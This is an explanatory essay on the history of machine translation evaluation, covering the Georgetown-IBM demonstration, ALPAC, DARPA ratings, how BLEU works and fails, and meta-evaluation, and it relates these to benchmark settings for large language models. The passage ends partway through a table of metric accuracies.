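# What Machine Translation Evaluation Teaches About Measuring AI Capability

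## The parts of a translation evaluation and the first disputes

Machine translation uses computers to turn text in one human language into another, and machine translation evaluation measures how good the results are. Researchers have evaluated translations since the 1950s, using panels of raters, reading tests, cost accounts and scoring programs, and they have often disagreed about what the scores mean. Their disputes are also relevant to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because developers test these models in much the same way, with a set of tasks, a standard of comparison, a grader and an average. Translation researchers have used these methods for some seventy years, so researchers today can check the field's old claims about progress against what happened next.

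### Why a translation is hard to mark

A translation test cannot have an answer key like an arithmetic test's, because there is no one "right" translation, as White and Taylor (1998) write in *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation*. Correct translations of the same text differ in word choice and word order, which Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, calls the main difficulty in scoring them by program.

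Translations are hard to evaluate because even a short sentence can have several correct versions. In 1954 a computer received the Russian *Mi pyeryedayem mislyi posryedstvom ryechi* (in a transliteration of the time) and printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." A human translator might prefer "We convey our thoughts through speech", and a colleague "Speech is how we pass on what we think".

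To evaluate the program on this sentence today, an organiser would put the Russian, called the source text, into a test set with several hundred other sentences. A test set that many teams share, with fixed scoring rules, is called a benchmark. The program's English translation is the system output. The organiser would usually also pay a professional translator for a reference translation, which serves as the standard of comparison. Each unit that gets a score is called a segment, which used to be one sentence and is now often a paragraph.

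A human rater then judges the output, commonly on adequacy and fluency. Adequacy is how well a translation keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency is how well it reads in the target language. The 1954 output, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", deserves a high mark for adequacy and perhaps a slightly lower one for fluency. "We hide thoughts by means of speech" is just as fluent but gets the meaning wrong. An organiser who can't afford raters can use a metric, a program that scores the quality of a translation without a human judge. A crude metric might count the words that the output shares with a reference translation. If the reference were "We convey our thoughts through speech", the 1954 output would share only three of its seven words and score poorly, even though it is a sound translation. BLEU, a metric from 2002, uses a more careful count of the same kind.

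The organiser next converts the marks to a scale from 0 to 1, so a rating of 4 on a five-point scale becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, and averages them over all segments. Suppose one system averages 0.75 and another 0.70. The organiser then claims that the first system is better at Russian, or that computers can now translate Russian well. Either claim is broader than the result, because it also covers texts that nobody tested and readers who did not take part.

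How well an average score supports a conclusion about translation quality depends on the evaluation's reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result with other raters or sentences, and validity is the degree to which it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. If raters all dislike long sentences, their scores will agree and so be reliable, but they will be less valid because they partly measure length.

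### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

The 1954 sentence comes from a public demonstration that IBM and Georgetown University gave in New York on 7 January. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations almost at once. The *New York Times* reported it on its front page the next day. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs what the machine was doing.

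The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. Its dictionary gave at most two English equivalents for each Russian item, with number codes that determined which one the program printed and whether it swapped that item with its neighbour. The stem *ugl-* was translated as "angle" before the ending *-a* and as "coal" before *-ya*. The developers had prepared a little over sixty sentences. Most concerned organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns ("They produce starch out of potatoes"). About twenty dealt with politics, law, military affairs and other subjects, and reporters liked to quote these. The set contained no negatives, questions or compound sentences, and nearly every verb was in the third person. Hutchins concludes that, for the sentences outside chemistry, the developers had written dictionary entries and codes specifically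 for the occasion.

As an evaluation, the demonstration had little beyond a source text and an output. The people who built the system also chose the sentences, and no independent rater scored the results. The narrow choice of sentences had made idiomatic English possible, and the reporters took that English as a sign of general ability. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, encouraged them by forecasting that electronic translation in important fields might well be an accomplished fact "five, perhaps three, years hence." Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as one hundred rule-tags, where the demonstration had used six.

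Funding followed slowly, and Georgetown received its first large grant in June 1956, after Soviet researchers had begun working on machine translation. Hutchins judges that sponsors in the following years gave more money and asked fewer questions than they should have. The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months, then abandoned it.

The demonstration proved that a program running on a real computer could choose between word meanings and word orders, whereas earlier work on machine translation had been theoretical. But the system's own developers picked the sentences, so the results gave no information about how it would handle sentences the developers had never seen. Dostert's forecast was entirely about such unseen sentences.

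### The ALPAC report

Ten years later, the three American agencies that had paid for this research (the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and the CIA) wanted to know whether to continue. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise them. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is only 34 pages long before the appendices, one of which describes a rating experiment by John B. Carroll, a Harvard psychologist and committee member. Carroll's measurements were far more careful than anything in the 1954 demonstration.

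Carroll took six English translations of a Russian book about machines and thought, three by human translators and three by computers. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all, and recruited 36 raters. Half were Harvard undergraduates with a background in science and no Russian, and half were native English speakers who read scientific Russian well. Each rater judged all 144 sentences but saw only one translation of each. The raters knew that computers had produced some of the translations, but not which ones.

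The raters first scored each sentence for intelligibility, without seeing the original, from 1 ("hopelessly unintelligible") to 9 (reads like ordinary text). Carroll measured fidelity, which corresponds to adequacy, indirectly. After studying the translation, the rater looked at the original and scored how much new information it added. A high score meant that the translation had lost or garbled that information. The students could not read the Russian, so they used a carefully prepared English reference translation instead.

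The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Point 5 on the scale describes a sentence whose general idea emerges "only after considerable study". Every human translation scored higher than every machine translation by a statistically significant margin, although some individual machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones. Scores varied little between raters but a lot between sentences, so Carroll advised evaluators to use many sentences and at least three or four raters.

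He also had some evidence that the ratings were valid, because the raters timed themselves with stopwatches and average reading times fell steadily as average ratings rose. The average ratings for intelligibility and fidelity were almost perfectly correlated. A single rating would therefore have done nearly as well as two for the output of the 1960s, which tended to be both clumsy and inaccurate. It would not be enough for a system that wrote smooth English but got the meaning wrong.

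ALPAC set these ratings beside evidence on use. In a separate study by the American Institutes for Research, readers of physics texts in unedited machine translation were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The committee then put a price on slow reading. If *C*<sub>H</sub> and *C*<sub>M</sub> are the costs of human and machine translation per 1,000 words, *W* the reader's hourly pay, *N* the number of readers, and *T*<sub>H</sub> and *T*<sub>M</sub> the hours that each of them needs to read 1,000 words of either kind, the saving from using the machine is

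*S* = *C*<sub>H</sub> − *C*<sub>M</sub> − *W N* (*T*<sub>M</sub> − *T*<sub>H</sub>).

Unedited machine output cost $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, $13.97 less than the government's cheapest translation service at $21.60. From Carroll's timings, the committee assumed that machine output took twice as long to read, 0.16 hours instead of 0.08. Readers earned $10 an hour, so the extra time cost 80 cents per reader, and 18 readers were enough to cancel the saving. Some translations probably had many more readers than that, since one agency made 175 copies of most of its translations.

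The comparison depends heavily on that doubling. With the 21 percent from the reading study, the machine would have stayed cheaper up to somewhere between 65 and 85 readers, and the number of copies in circulation is not the number of readers. The case against hand-corrected machine output was stronger. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for it, against $33 for outside contractors, and waited an average of 109 days per document. In a test for the committee, 23 translators averaged 8.7 words a minute whether they translated from scratch or corrected machine output, though correcting slowed the fast translators and sped up the slow ones.

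The committee concluded that no one had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that it was not "in immediate prospect". It also found that the country had more translators than it could employ. It recommended support for computational linguistics as a science and for practical improvements to translation. Among those improvements, it listed better evaluation methods first.

Hutchins (1996) writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation research for some twenty years and persuaded the public that the field was hopeless. He also cautions against exaggerating its effect. Projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had closed before it appeared, Georgetown had received no funds after 1963, and the University of Texas carried on until 1975. Nelson (1967), who covered the report for the journal *Science*, likewise wrote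 that sponsors had been losing faith and cutting budgets for four or five years.

R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, immediately complained to Nelson that the committee had not discussed the matter with his team or studied the people who used machine translation. At the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists had regularly used unedited output over the previous two years and were satisfied with it, mainly because it arrived sooner than a human translation would have. Their experience is evidence against treating intelligibility ratings as a measure of usefulness. A physicist who wants to know this week whether a Russian paper matters to his work can tolerate a translation rated 5 on Carroll's scale.

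Hutchins raises two more objections. First, the committee printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration next to recent machine translations of an article about space biology and remarked that the older ones were more readable. The 1954 sentences were a poor baseline because the demonstration was built around them, while the later systems had to translate unprepared text. Second, the committee considered only the needs of American agencies that read Russian, leaving out commerce and every other language.

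None of this overturns Carroll's ratings, and Hutchins agrees that the quality was poor. The evidence showed what systems could do in about 1964 and what one group of customers would gain from them, but not what later systems would do. The committee said sudden success was possible but "very unlikely". The public heard that machine translation had failed. Macdonald promised freely usable machine translation within four to five years, about the same time frame Dostert had given in 1954.

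### The DARPA evaluations and the price of human judgement

In the early 1990s, the American government resumed its support through the Defense Department's research agency, then called ARPA and now DARPA. The agency funded three systems that had little in common. IBM's Candide used statistical methods to translate French. Pangloss, from three universities, used linguistic knowledge to translate Spanish. Dragon Systems' Lingstat combined the two approaches for Japanese. The agency wanted to compare their progress, and *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) is unusually frank about how hard that was.

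For the first round, in 1992, the evaluators had professionals translate English newspaper articles into French, Spanish and Japanese. The systems translated them back, and readers answered questions about the content. Since every article had started out in English, scores for different languages looked comparable. But no one could tell whether the system or the professional translator had lost a fact, so the evaluators gave up the comparison. They also tried panels of professional translators, who graded the output as if a human candidate had written it. They dropped that method too, because it was hard to find enough experts who were free for a week, and the experts struggled to agree.

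Later rounds used three tests with ordinary English speakers. For adequacy, raters judged how much of the information in each fragment of a professional translation they could find in the machine's version. For fluency, they judged how well each sentence read as English, without seeing a reference translation. For comprehension, they answered six multiple-choice questions on each passage. The evaluators dropped an early plan to score people using the systems as aids, because those results depended on the person's skill and the screen design as much as on the translation program.

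In January 1994 thirty raters made 23,060 judgements, about 769 each in a single day. On French, Candide scored 0.524 for fluency, close to the best commercial system's 0.554, but only 0.638 for adequacy against that system's 0.786. Of the three systems tested on Japanese, Lingstat came first in comprehension, with 0.509, and last in both fluency and adequacy, so whether it ranked best or worst depended on the measure. The agreement Carroll had found between measures did not hold for these systems, though three are too few to conclude much from the reversal. White and colleagues also found that scores shifted with the rater, the text, the subject area and the order of passages in the booklet. Pangloss seemed to have got worse since 1993, but this turned out to be because of how they had built the earlier test.

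They responded by raising the number of texts per language from 20 to 100 for August 1994 and planning five times as many judgements per system, including about 3,025 for adequacy. White and Taylor later wrote that the method gave meaningful answers but was expensive, because it needed large numbers of translations, raters and decisions to offset the subjectivity of each judgement. They wanted a reusable method that needed few people.

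A sponsor who compares systems once or twice a year can pay for that many judgements, but a developer who changes a program every day cannot. Papineni gave developers' need for constant evaluation as the reason to build automatic methods that approximate human judgement, and he and his colleagues at IBM produced one such method, BLEU.

Human evaluation continued after automatic metrics arrived. Researchers have met every year since 2006 at WMT, a machine translation workshop that became a conference in 2016. In its shared tasks, many systems translate the same new texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which the organisers tested 60 systems, arranged human ratings for half of the 30 language pairs, and published the source texts, outputs, references and judgements. For the 2026 round, WMT (2026)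 again promised "unseen documents" and human ratings, but announced that many language pairs would have no human reference.

Much of what is known about faults in translation evaluation comes from these yearly comparisons. Each part of the procedure that can go wrong has a counterpart in testing a frontier model.

| Part of a translation evaluation | Counterpart for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Source texts in the test set | Questions or tasks in a benchmark |
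| System output | The model's answer, or the record of its actions on a longer task |
| Reference translation | Answer key, model solution or a set of automatic checks |
| Human rater | Expert grader, or a user who picks the better of two answers |
| Metric | Scoring program, or an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to grade the output of another system) |
| Average score over segments | Share of tasks solved, or average grade |
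| Professional translator's score | Human baseline: the measured performance of stated people under stated conditions |
| Claim that a system translates well | Claim that a model can do a kind of work, or lacks a dangerous ability |

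## BLEU: how counting shared words works and where it fails

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", in *Bleu* (2002). The metric scores a machine translation by counting the word sequences that also appear in one or more reference translations. Almost every research paper on machine translation in the 2010s reported BLEU scores, so a flaw in the way it counts could mislead the field about which ideas worked.

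### Computing the score

The program first splits the output and the reference into words and lists their n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring words. "The new budget" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram. For each length from one to four, the program counts how many of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference, then divides by the number of n-grams in the output. The four fractions are the precisions *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub>. The designers meant single-word matches to reflect adequacy and longer matches to reflect fluency.

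An n-gram counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule called clipping. Without clipping, an output of "the" repeated ten times would have perfect single-word precision against any reference containing that word. If the reference has "the" twice, clipping lowers the precision to 2/10.

Precision takes no account of what the output leaves out, so a system could score well by translating only the easy words. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. If *c* is the number of words in the output and *r* the number in the reference,

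BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and otherwise BP = exp(1 − *r*/*c*).

An output half as long as the reference gets a penalty of exp(−1), or about 0.37. The complete formula is

BLEU = BP × exp[(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + log *p*<sub>2</sub> + log *p*<sub>3</sub> + log *p*<sub>4</sub>) / 4].

The second factor is the geometric mean of the precisions, the fourth root of their product. Scores run from 0 to 1, and papers usually multiply them by 100, so 0.25 becomes 25 points. If a test set has several references, an n-gram may match any of them, and the program takes *r* from the reference closest in length to the output.

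Suppose the reference is the ten-word sentence "the committee did not approve the new budget on Friday". Output A is "the committee did approve the new budget on Friday". Output B is "on Friday the panel rejected the proposed budget".

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| *p*<sub>1</sub> | 9/9 | 5/8 |
| *p*<sub>2</sub> | 7/8 | 1/7 |
| *p*<sub>3</sub> | 5/7 | 0/6 |
| *p*<sub>4</sub> | 3/6 | 0/5 |
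| BP | 0.895 | 0.779 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0 |

Output A reverses the meaning but gets a very high score of 0.67. Without "not", the 2-gram "did approve" and the longer n-grams around the gap don't match the reference, and the output gets a small length penalty. Leaving out "new" instead would give the same fractions and the same score, because the formula gives every word equal weight. Output B reports the decision correctly but scores zero, because it has no run of three words in common with the reference and the formula multiplies the fractions together. Developers who need scores for single sentences use smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers, but output B would still score far below output A.

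Papineni's team designed BLEU for whole test sets, with large documents and several references in mind, but researchers often apply it to single sentences with one reference (Song, Cohn and Specia, 2013). On a test set, the program adds up the matches and the totals over all segments before dividing, so a segment without a four-word match no longer produces a zero. If outputs A and B were the only two segments of a test set, *p*<sub>4</sub> would be 3/11 and the overall score 0.39.

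Over thousands of segments, this pooling averages out chance differences in wording, since a system whose synonym misses the reference in one sentence will match it in another. But it doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction. A system that tends to write "rejected" where human translators write "did not approve" loses matches each time, however large the test set. Dropped negations also still have little effect on the score, because each one removes only a handful of matches from many thousands.

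### Why developers adopted it

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, recount that BLEU was originally supported by evidence that its scores agreed with people's ranking of five Chinese-to-English systems and separated human translations from machine ones. Five is a small sample, and a metric can correctly rank five systems of very different quality but fail on similar ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provided more support in its yearly evaluations, where BLEU's rankings for Arabic and Chinese agreed with human ratings in many cases.

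BLEU also solved the cost problem of the DARPA evaluations. Once someone had paid for the references, a developer could score any number of systems in seconds and get the same result each time. The program needed little adjustment for a new language. Developers soon began using software to tune a system's settings to maximize its BLEU score on sample texts. In 2018 the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics gave Papineni and colleagues its Test-of-Time award.

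### Equal scores for unequal translations

BLEU checks word order only within n-grams. The position of a matching n-gram in the sentence makes no difference, so anyone can shuffle the matching pieces without lowering the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues worked out how many such shuffles there are. Their example was a system's description of a prisoner who "appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane", followed by a garbled phrase about Miami. Counting punctuation marks, the output had 18 tokens, and 10 of its 2-grams occurred in the references. They cut the sentence wherever two neighbouring tokens did not form a matching 2-gram. With *k* tokens and *b* matching 2-grams, this gives *k* − *b* pieces, and so at least

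(*k* − *b*)! = (18 − 10)! = 8! = 40,320

orders with a score at least as high. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". For some sentences from a leading system of 2005, the number was above 10<sup>73</sup>. Words that match nothing are replaceable as well. Putting "black" and "helicopters" in place of "when" and "taken" leaves the score unchanged.

No working system would produce most of these sentences, and Callison-Burch and colleagues accept that the variants are artificial. The number of variants also shrinks as translations get closer to the reference. Output A above breaks in only one place, so the method yields a single alternative, "approve the new budget on Friday the committee did". The argument proves that BLEU can rise without any improvement in the translation, but not how often that happens in practice, so the researchers turned to two comparisons with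 human raters.

In the 2005 NIST evaluation, seven entries translated Arabic into English. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. In one sentence, the reference translation reported that the Iranian minister Kharazi "would boycott" a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The judges' top-ranked entry used "will not attend" and "interfering", and they gave it 4s and 5s out of 5 for adequacy and fluency. The entry that came second by BLEU omitted the boycott and scored 2s and 3s. Yet the two translations had similar numbers of matches, with 24 single words and 12 four-word runs for the better translation and 27 and 10 for the worse one.

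The judges' favourite was partly the work of English speakers, who saw only machine translations of the Arabic phrases, chose among them and edited the result. The example is therefore weak evidence about comparisons between programs, but the finished text was still better, and BLEU placed it near the bottom.

In the other comparison, which involved only programs, Callison-Burch and colleagues tested Systran, a commercial system that translated French by hand-written rules, against two statistical systems that learned from the proceedings of the European Parliament. One statistical system learned from all the available text, and the other from only a sixty-fourth of it, an amount chosen so that its BLEU score would be just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system and found Systran far better than its last place by BLEU suggested. The test sentences came from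 the same parliamentary proceedings as the statistical systems' training text, which probably helped those systems match the wording of the references.

### The case for BLEU

Callison-Burch and colleagues thought researchers should keep using BLEU for some purposes. The other six NIST entries were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts. Differences in BLEU accounted for 87 percent of the variation in adequacy ratings among these six, but only 14 percent when the human-aided entry was included. They therefore recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to one system, for comparing systems that work in similar ways, and, until someone produced a better metric, for tuning settings. They advised against using it to compare systems of different types.

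The recommendation makes sense because two versions of one system mostly produce the same words and sentence patterns. When BLEU scores one version too low because its valid wording differs from the reference, it tends to score the other too low by a similar amount. The difference between their scores is therefore more trustworthy than either score alone.

The strongest evidence for BLEU is the record of the field that used it. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) mostly criticises careless reporting, but it calls the metric a boon that guided the field through fifteen years of improving quality. It gives part of the credit to the larger human evaluations that ran alongside BLEU. Developers could use BLEU to test many more ideas between those evaluations, which could then show whether higher scores meant better translations for readers.

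Counting n-grams is still useful. *TensorBLEU* (2025) offers a faster version of BLEU for scoring sentences during training. Instead of scoring translations, *BLEUBERI* (2025) uses BLEU to score answers to general instructions against reference answers written by large language models. BLEU's agreement with human preferences came surprisingly close to that of the best reward models, neural networks trained on human choices to predict which answer people will prefer. More references improved the agreement, especially when stronger models wrote them.

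### Many scores under one name

A BLEU score also depends on settings that papers often leave out. The most important is tokenisation, the way a program splits text into the units it counts. The program may treat "rich-text" as one word or two, and may or may not separate the full stop from "Friday." Each choice changes which n-grams the reference contains and how many of them an output can match.

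Post measured the effect by scoring the same translations in several common ways. One system's German-to-English output scored 31.2 with a widely used tokeniser and 33.0 with the official WMT script. That 1.8-point gap was larger than many of the improvements reported in papers. For English to Russian, the same switch lowered the score from 33.3 to 32.0, so no fixed correction could convert one score into the other. The number of references mattered even more. One system's English-to-Finnish output scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

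Post then tried to find out which settings seven influential papers had used, but could not tell for four of them. One of the four was the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Many authors also did not specify which version of WMT's 2014 English-to-German test set they had used, the one with 2,737 sentences or the one with 3,004.

Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that takes plain output, does the tokenising itself, and downloads the references for standard test sets so that users never handle them. It also prints a short line listing the test set, number of references and other settings, which authors can copy into their papers. Two scores with identical lines are comparable. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes SacreBLEU as the standard for final, published results.

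Even a shared tool like SacreBLEU can be unsuitable for some tasks. Sign language researchers often write signs as labels such as "HAMBURG1*", and SacreBLEU's default setting splits off the asterisks and counts them as words. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example in which the same output scores 25.61 with this setting and 10.18 with tokenisation turned off.

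Translation researchers continued to rely heavily on BLEU. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8 percent of them, and 74.3 percent used it without another metric or a human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, the share that used only BLEU rose to 82.1 percent. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics over the decade, but 89 percent of these never appeared in another translation paper at the same conferences.

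Nearly 40 percent of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers. Copied scores come without the translations behind them, so no one can run a significance test, which checks whether a difference could be due to chance. Use of these tests peaked at 65 percent of papers in 2011 and became much rarer after 2016. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers, or 17.4 percent, had every fault: they relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, used neither SacreBLEU nor a significance test, and compared systems built from different data. Marie and colleagues note that the conclusions of such papers may still be right, but the experiments do not support them.

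They also showed how easily a false gain can arise. They took one system's Japanese-to-English output from WMT 2020 and changed only how they processed the text before scoring, which raised the score from 25.5 to 27.8. On the same test, a rival system led this one by a statistically significant 1.1 BLEU points, yet the human raters ranked this one first. A significance test can rule out luck in the choice of sentences, but it doesn't show whether the metric measures quality.

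### How the style of the reference affects the score

Even with identical software and settings, a BLEU score depends on how the translator wrote the reference. Professional translators tend to follow the word order and structure of the source, which gives their work some traits of translationese. A system that also follows the source closely will share more n-grams with such a reference than one that writes more naturally.

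Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested this on English-to-German translation. They asked linguists to paraphrase the WMT 2019 references as much as possible without changing the meaning, and scored three systems against both the original references and the paraphrases. The first system was trained only on human translations. The second added a program that rewrites the output into more natural German. The third used back-translation, extra training examples made by machine-translating real German text into English.

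| | Plain system | With automatic rewriting | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adequacy rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the standard references, BLEU gave the highest score to the system that people liked least. With the paraphrased references, it ranked the systems in the same order as people did, though only 0.4 points separated the best from the worst. Paraphrasing also helped in larger comparisons. Human raters liked Facebook's entry best at WMT 2019. Among the seven best systems, BLEU ranked it sixth with the standard references and first with the paraphrased ones. Paraphrasing also improved BLEU's overall agreement with human rankings for both the 2018 and the 2019 entries.

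The matching n-grams help explain the change. Against the standard references, the most frequent four-token match in Facebook's output was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. Against the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which carry more of the content. The paraphrases worked better as references even though raters had judged them slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 versus 85.3). Adding a second standard reference helped little, probably because both had the same stylistic patterns.

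These results mean that researchers may have dropped good methods because BLEU did not reward them. Freitag and colleagues ask whether this happened to techniques that produce more natural text. In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues asked the same about attempts to use grammar and word meanings, which had failed to raise BLEU scores, and suggested having people rate those systems again.

### Prompts and scoring scripts in language-model tests

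Benchmarks for large language models have the same problem with hidden settings, even when the questions are multiple-choice and each answer is either right or wrong. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the scoring code.

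The three programs in use had slightly different prompts and quite different scoring rules. The original code from Berkeley compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest as its answer. Stanford's HELM counted an answer as correct only if the right letter was the model's most probable next word out of its whole vocabulary. The leaderboard used an early 2023 version of the Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together.

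| Model | Original code | HELM | Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

The choice of program changed LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 percentage points on the same questions. Falcon-40B ranked below both LLaMA models under the first two methods and above them under the third. The method that lowered the strongest model's score raised the weakest model's, so, as with Post's tokenisers, no fixed correction could have made the scores comparable. The Harness's developers rewrote their code to match the original, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard.

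In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) compare such cases with BLEU before SacreBLEU. They recommend that developers publish the exact prompts, the scoring code with its version, and the model's outputs. In their test on German exam questions, rewording the instructions moved one of three small models from second place to last.

For newer models on simple tests, the wording of the instructions seems to matter less. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model scored between 74 and 80 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, under different prompts and settings. The test has only 198 questions, so differences of that size could be chance. Rewording the questions themselves may affect scores more. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks, phrasing the same problems in different valid ways, and found an average gap of 74.7 percentage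 points between the highest and lowest accuracy. The effect of a typical rewording can't be inferred from that gap, because it compares only the extremes.

On longer tasks, the largest differences come from the scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold shifted results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* also reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least computing resources, while the top models on such leaderboards are often only a few points apart. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set each task's time, processor and memory limits, a fix much like Post's.

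Fixed settings cannot do as much for AI benchmarks as SacreBLEU did for translation, because BLEU always gives the same score for the same text, while a language model or an LLM judge may act differently on each run. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 complete runs of one tool-use benchmark with the same configuration gave scores from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, therefore uses two separate checks. It applies another scoring rule to stored answers to isolate the effect of the scoring script, and it generates new answers to see how much the result depends on the prompt and the model's settings.

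## How a metric is checked against human judgement

BLEU's designers defended it by showing that its scores agreed with people's ranking of five systems. Researchers call this kind of check meta-evaluation. They gather translations from many systems, ask people to rate them, score the same translations with the metric, and measure how well the two sets of scores agree. WMT has done this for competing metrics every year since the late 2000s. The measured agreement depends on which systems are included and how researchers calculate it, and for some years the usual calculation made metrics look more trustworthy than they were.

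### How one bad system inflates a correlation

In 2014 WMT adopted the Pearson correlation, *r*, as its measure of agreement. If *h*<sub>i</sub> is the average human score of system *i*, *m*<sub>i</sub> its metric score, and *h̄* and *m̄* the averages over all systems, then

*r* = Σ(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h̄*)(*m*<sub>i</sub> − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h̄*)² × Σ(*m*<sub>i</sub> − *m̄*)²].

The result is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one.

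Suppose people give four systems scores of 80, 81, 82 and 83, and the metric gives them 31, 30, 31 and 30. Then *r* is −0.45, and the metric is no help in choosing among them. If a fifth, broken system gets 50 from people and 10 from the metric, *r* rises to 0.99, although the metric is no better than before at separating the four good systems. The broken system is so far below both averages that it supplies 80 percent of the sum in the numerator of *r*. The other four systems are now above both averages, so they also count as agreement.

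Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for this effect in the 2019 WMT results. To identify extreme systems by a fixed rule, they subtracted the median human score from each system's score and divided the result by 1.483 times the median absolute distance from that median. They removed any system whose result was above 2.5 or below −2.5. One terrible system barely changes either median, so it can't inflate the divisor enough to avoid removal. In the example above, the median score is 81 and the median distance is 1, so the broken system's result is about −21.

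| Metric and language pair | *r*, all systems | *r*, without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| BLEU, English to German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM, English to German | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2, English to German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU, Gujarati to English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

With all 22 English-to-German systems in the sample, BLEU looked almost as good as ESIM, a neural metric trained on human ratings. Without the two outliers, ESIM was clearly ahead. The correlation for YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference, came entirely from one very poor system. In the Gujarati result, removing the outlier raised the correlation, because most metrics had scored a poor system too highly. Reporting only the correlation without outliers would hide that fault in the metrics.

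Four systems of similar quality are too few for a stable correlation, whether they are good or bad. In 2019, the WMT organisers found that when they kept only the four best systems, the correlation between metrics and human scores fell towards zero or below in seven of 18 language pairs. This suggested that metrics stop working on good translations, but Mathur and colleagues thought the data could not support that conclusion. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was −1 for the top four systems and 1 for those ranked second to fifth.

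### Choosing the better of two systems

A developer usually wants to know which of two systems is better. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, therefore measured pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric and human raters put in the same order. Guessing would give about 50 percent. In the five-system example, *r* is 0.99, but the metric orders only five of the ten pairs correctly if its ties count as errors. Pairwise accuracy also works when a metric's scores have different scales for different languages, because it depends only on which system in each pair scores higher.

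Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft used about 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 systems, which the company collected from mid-2018 to early 2021. Paid bilingual raters scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the source text, without seeing a reference translation. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for all system pairs, for pairs whose human ratings differed by a statistically significant amount, and for a subset of those that leaves out the pairs with the most obvious differences.

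| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 significant pairs | 541 closer significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 90.6 |
| COMET without references | 83.2 | 95.3 | 89.1 |
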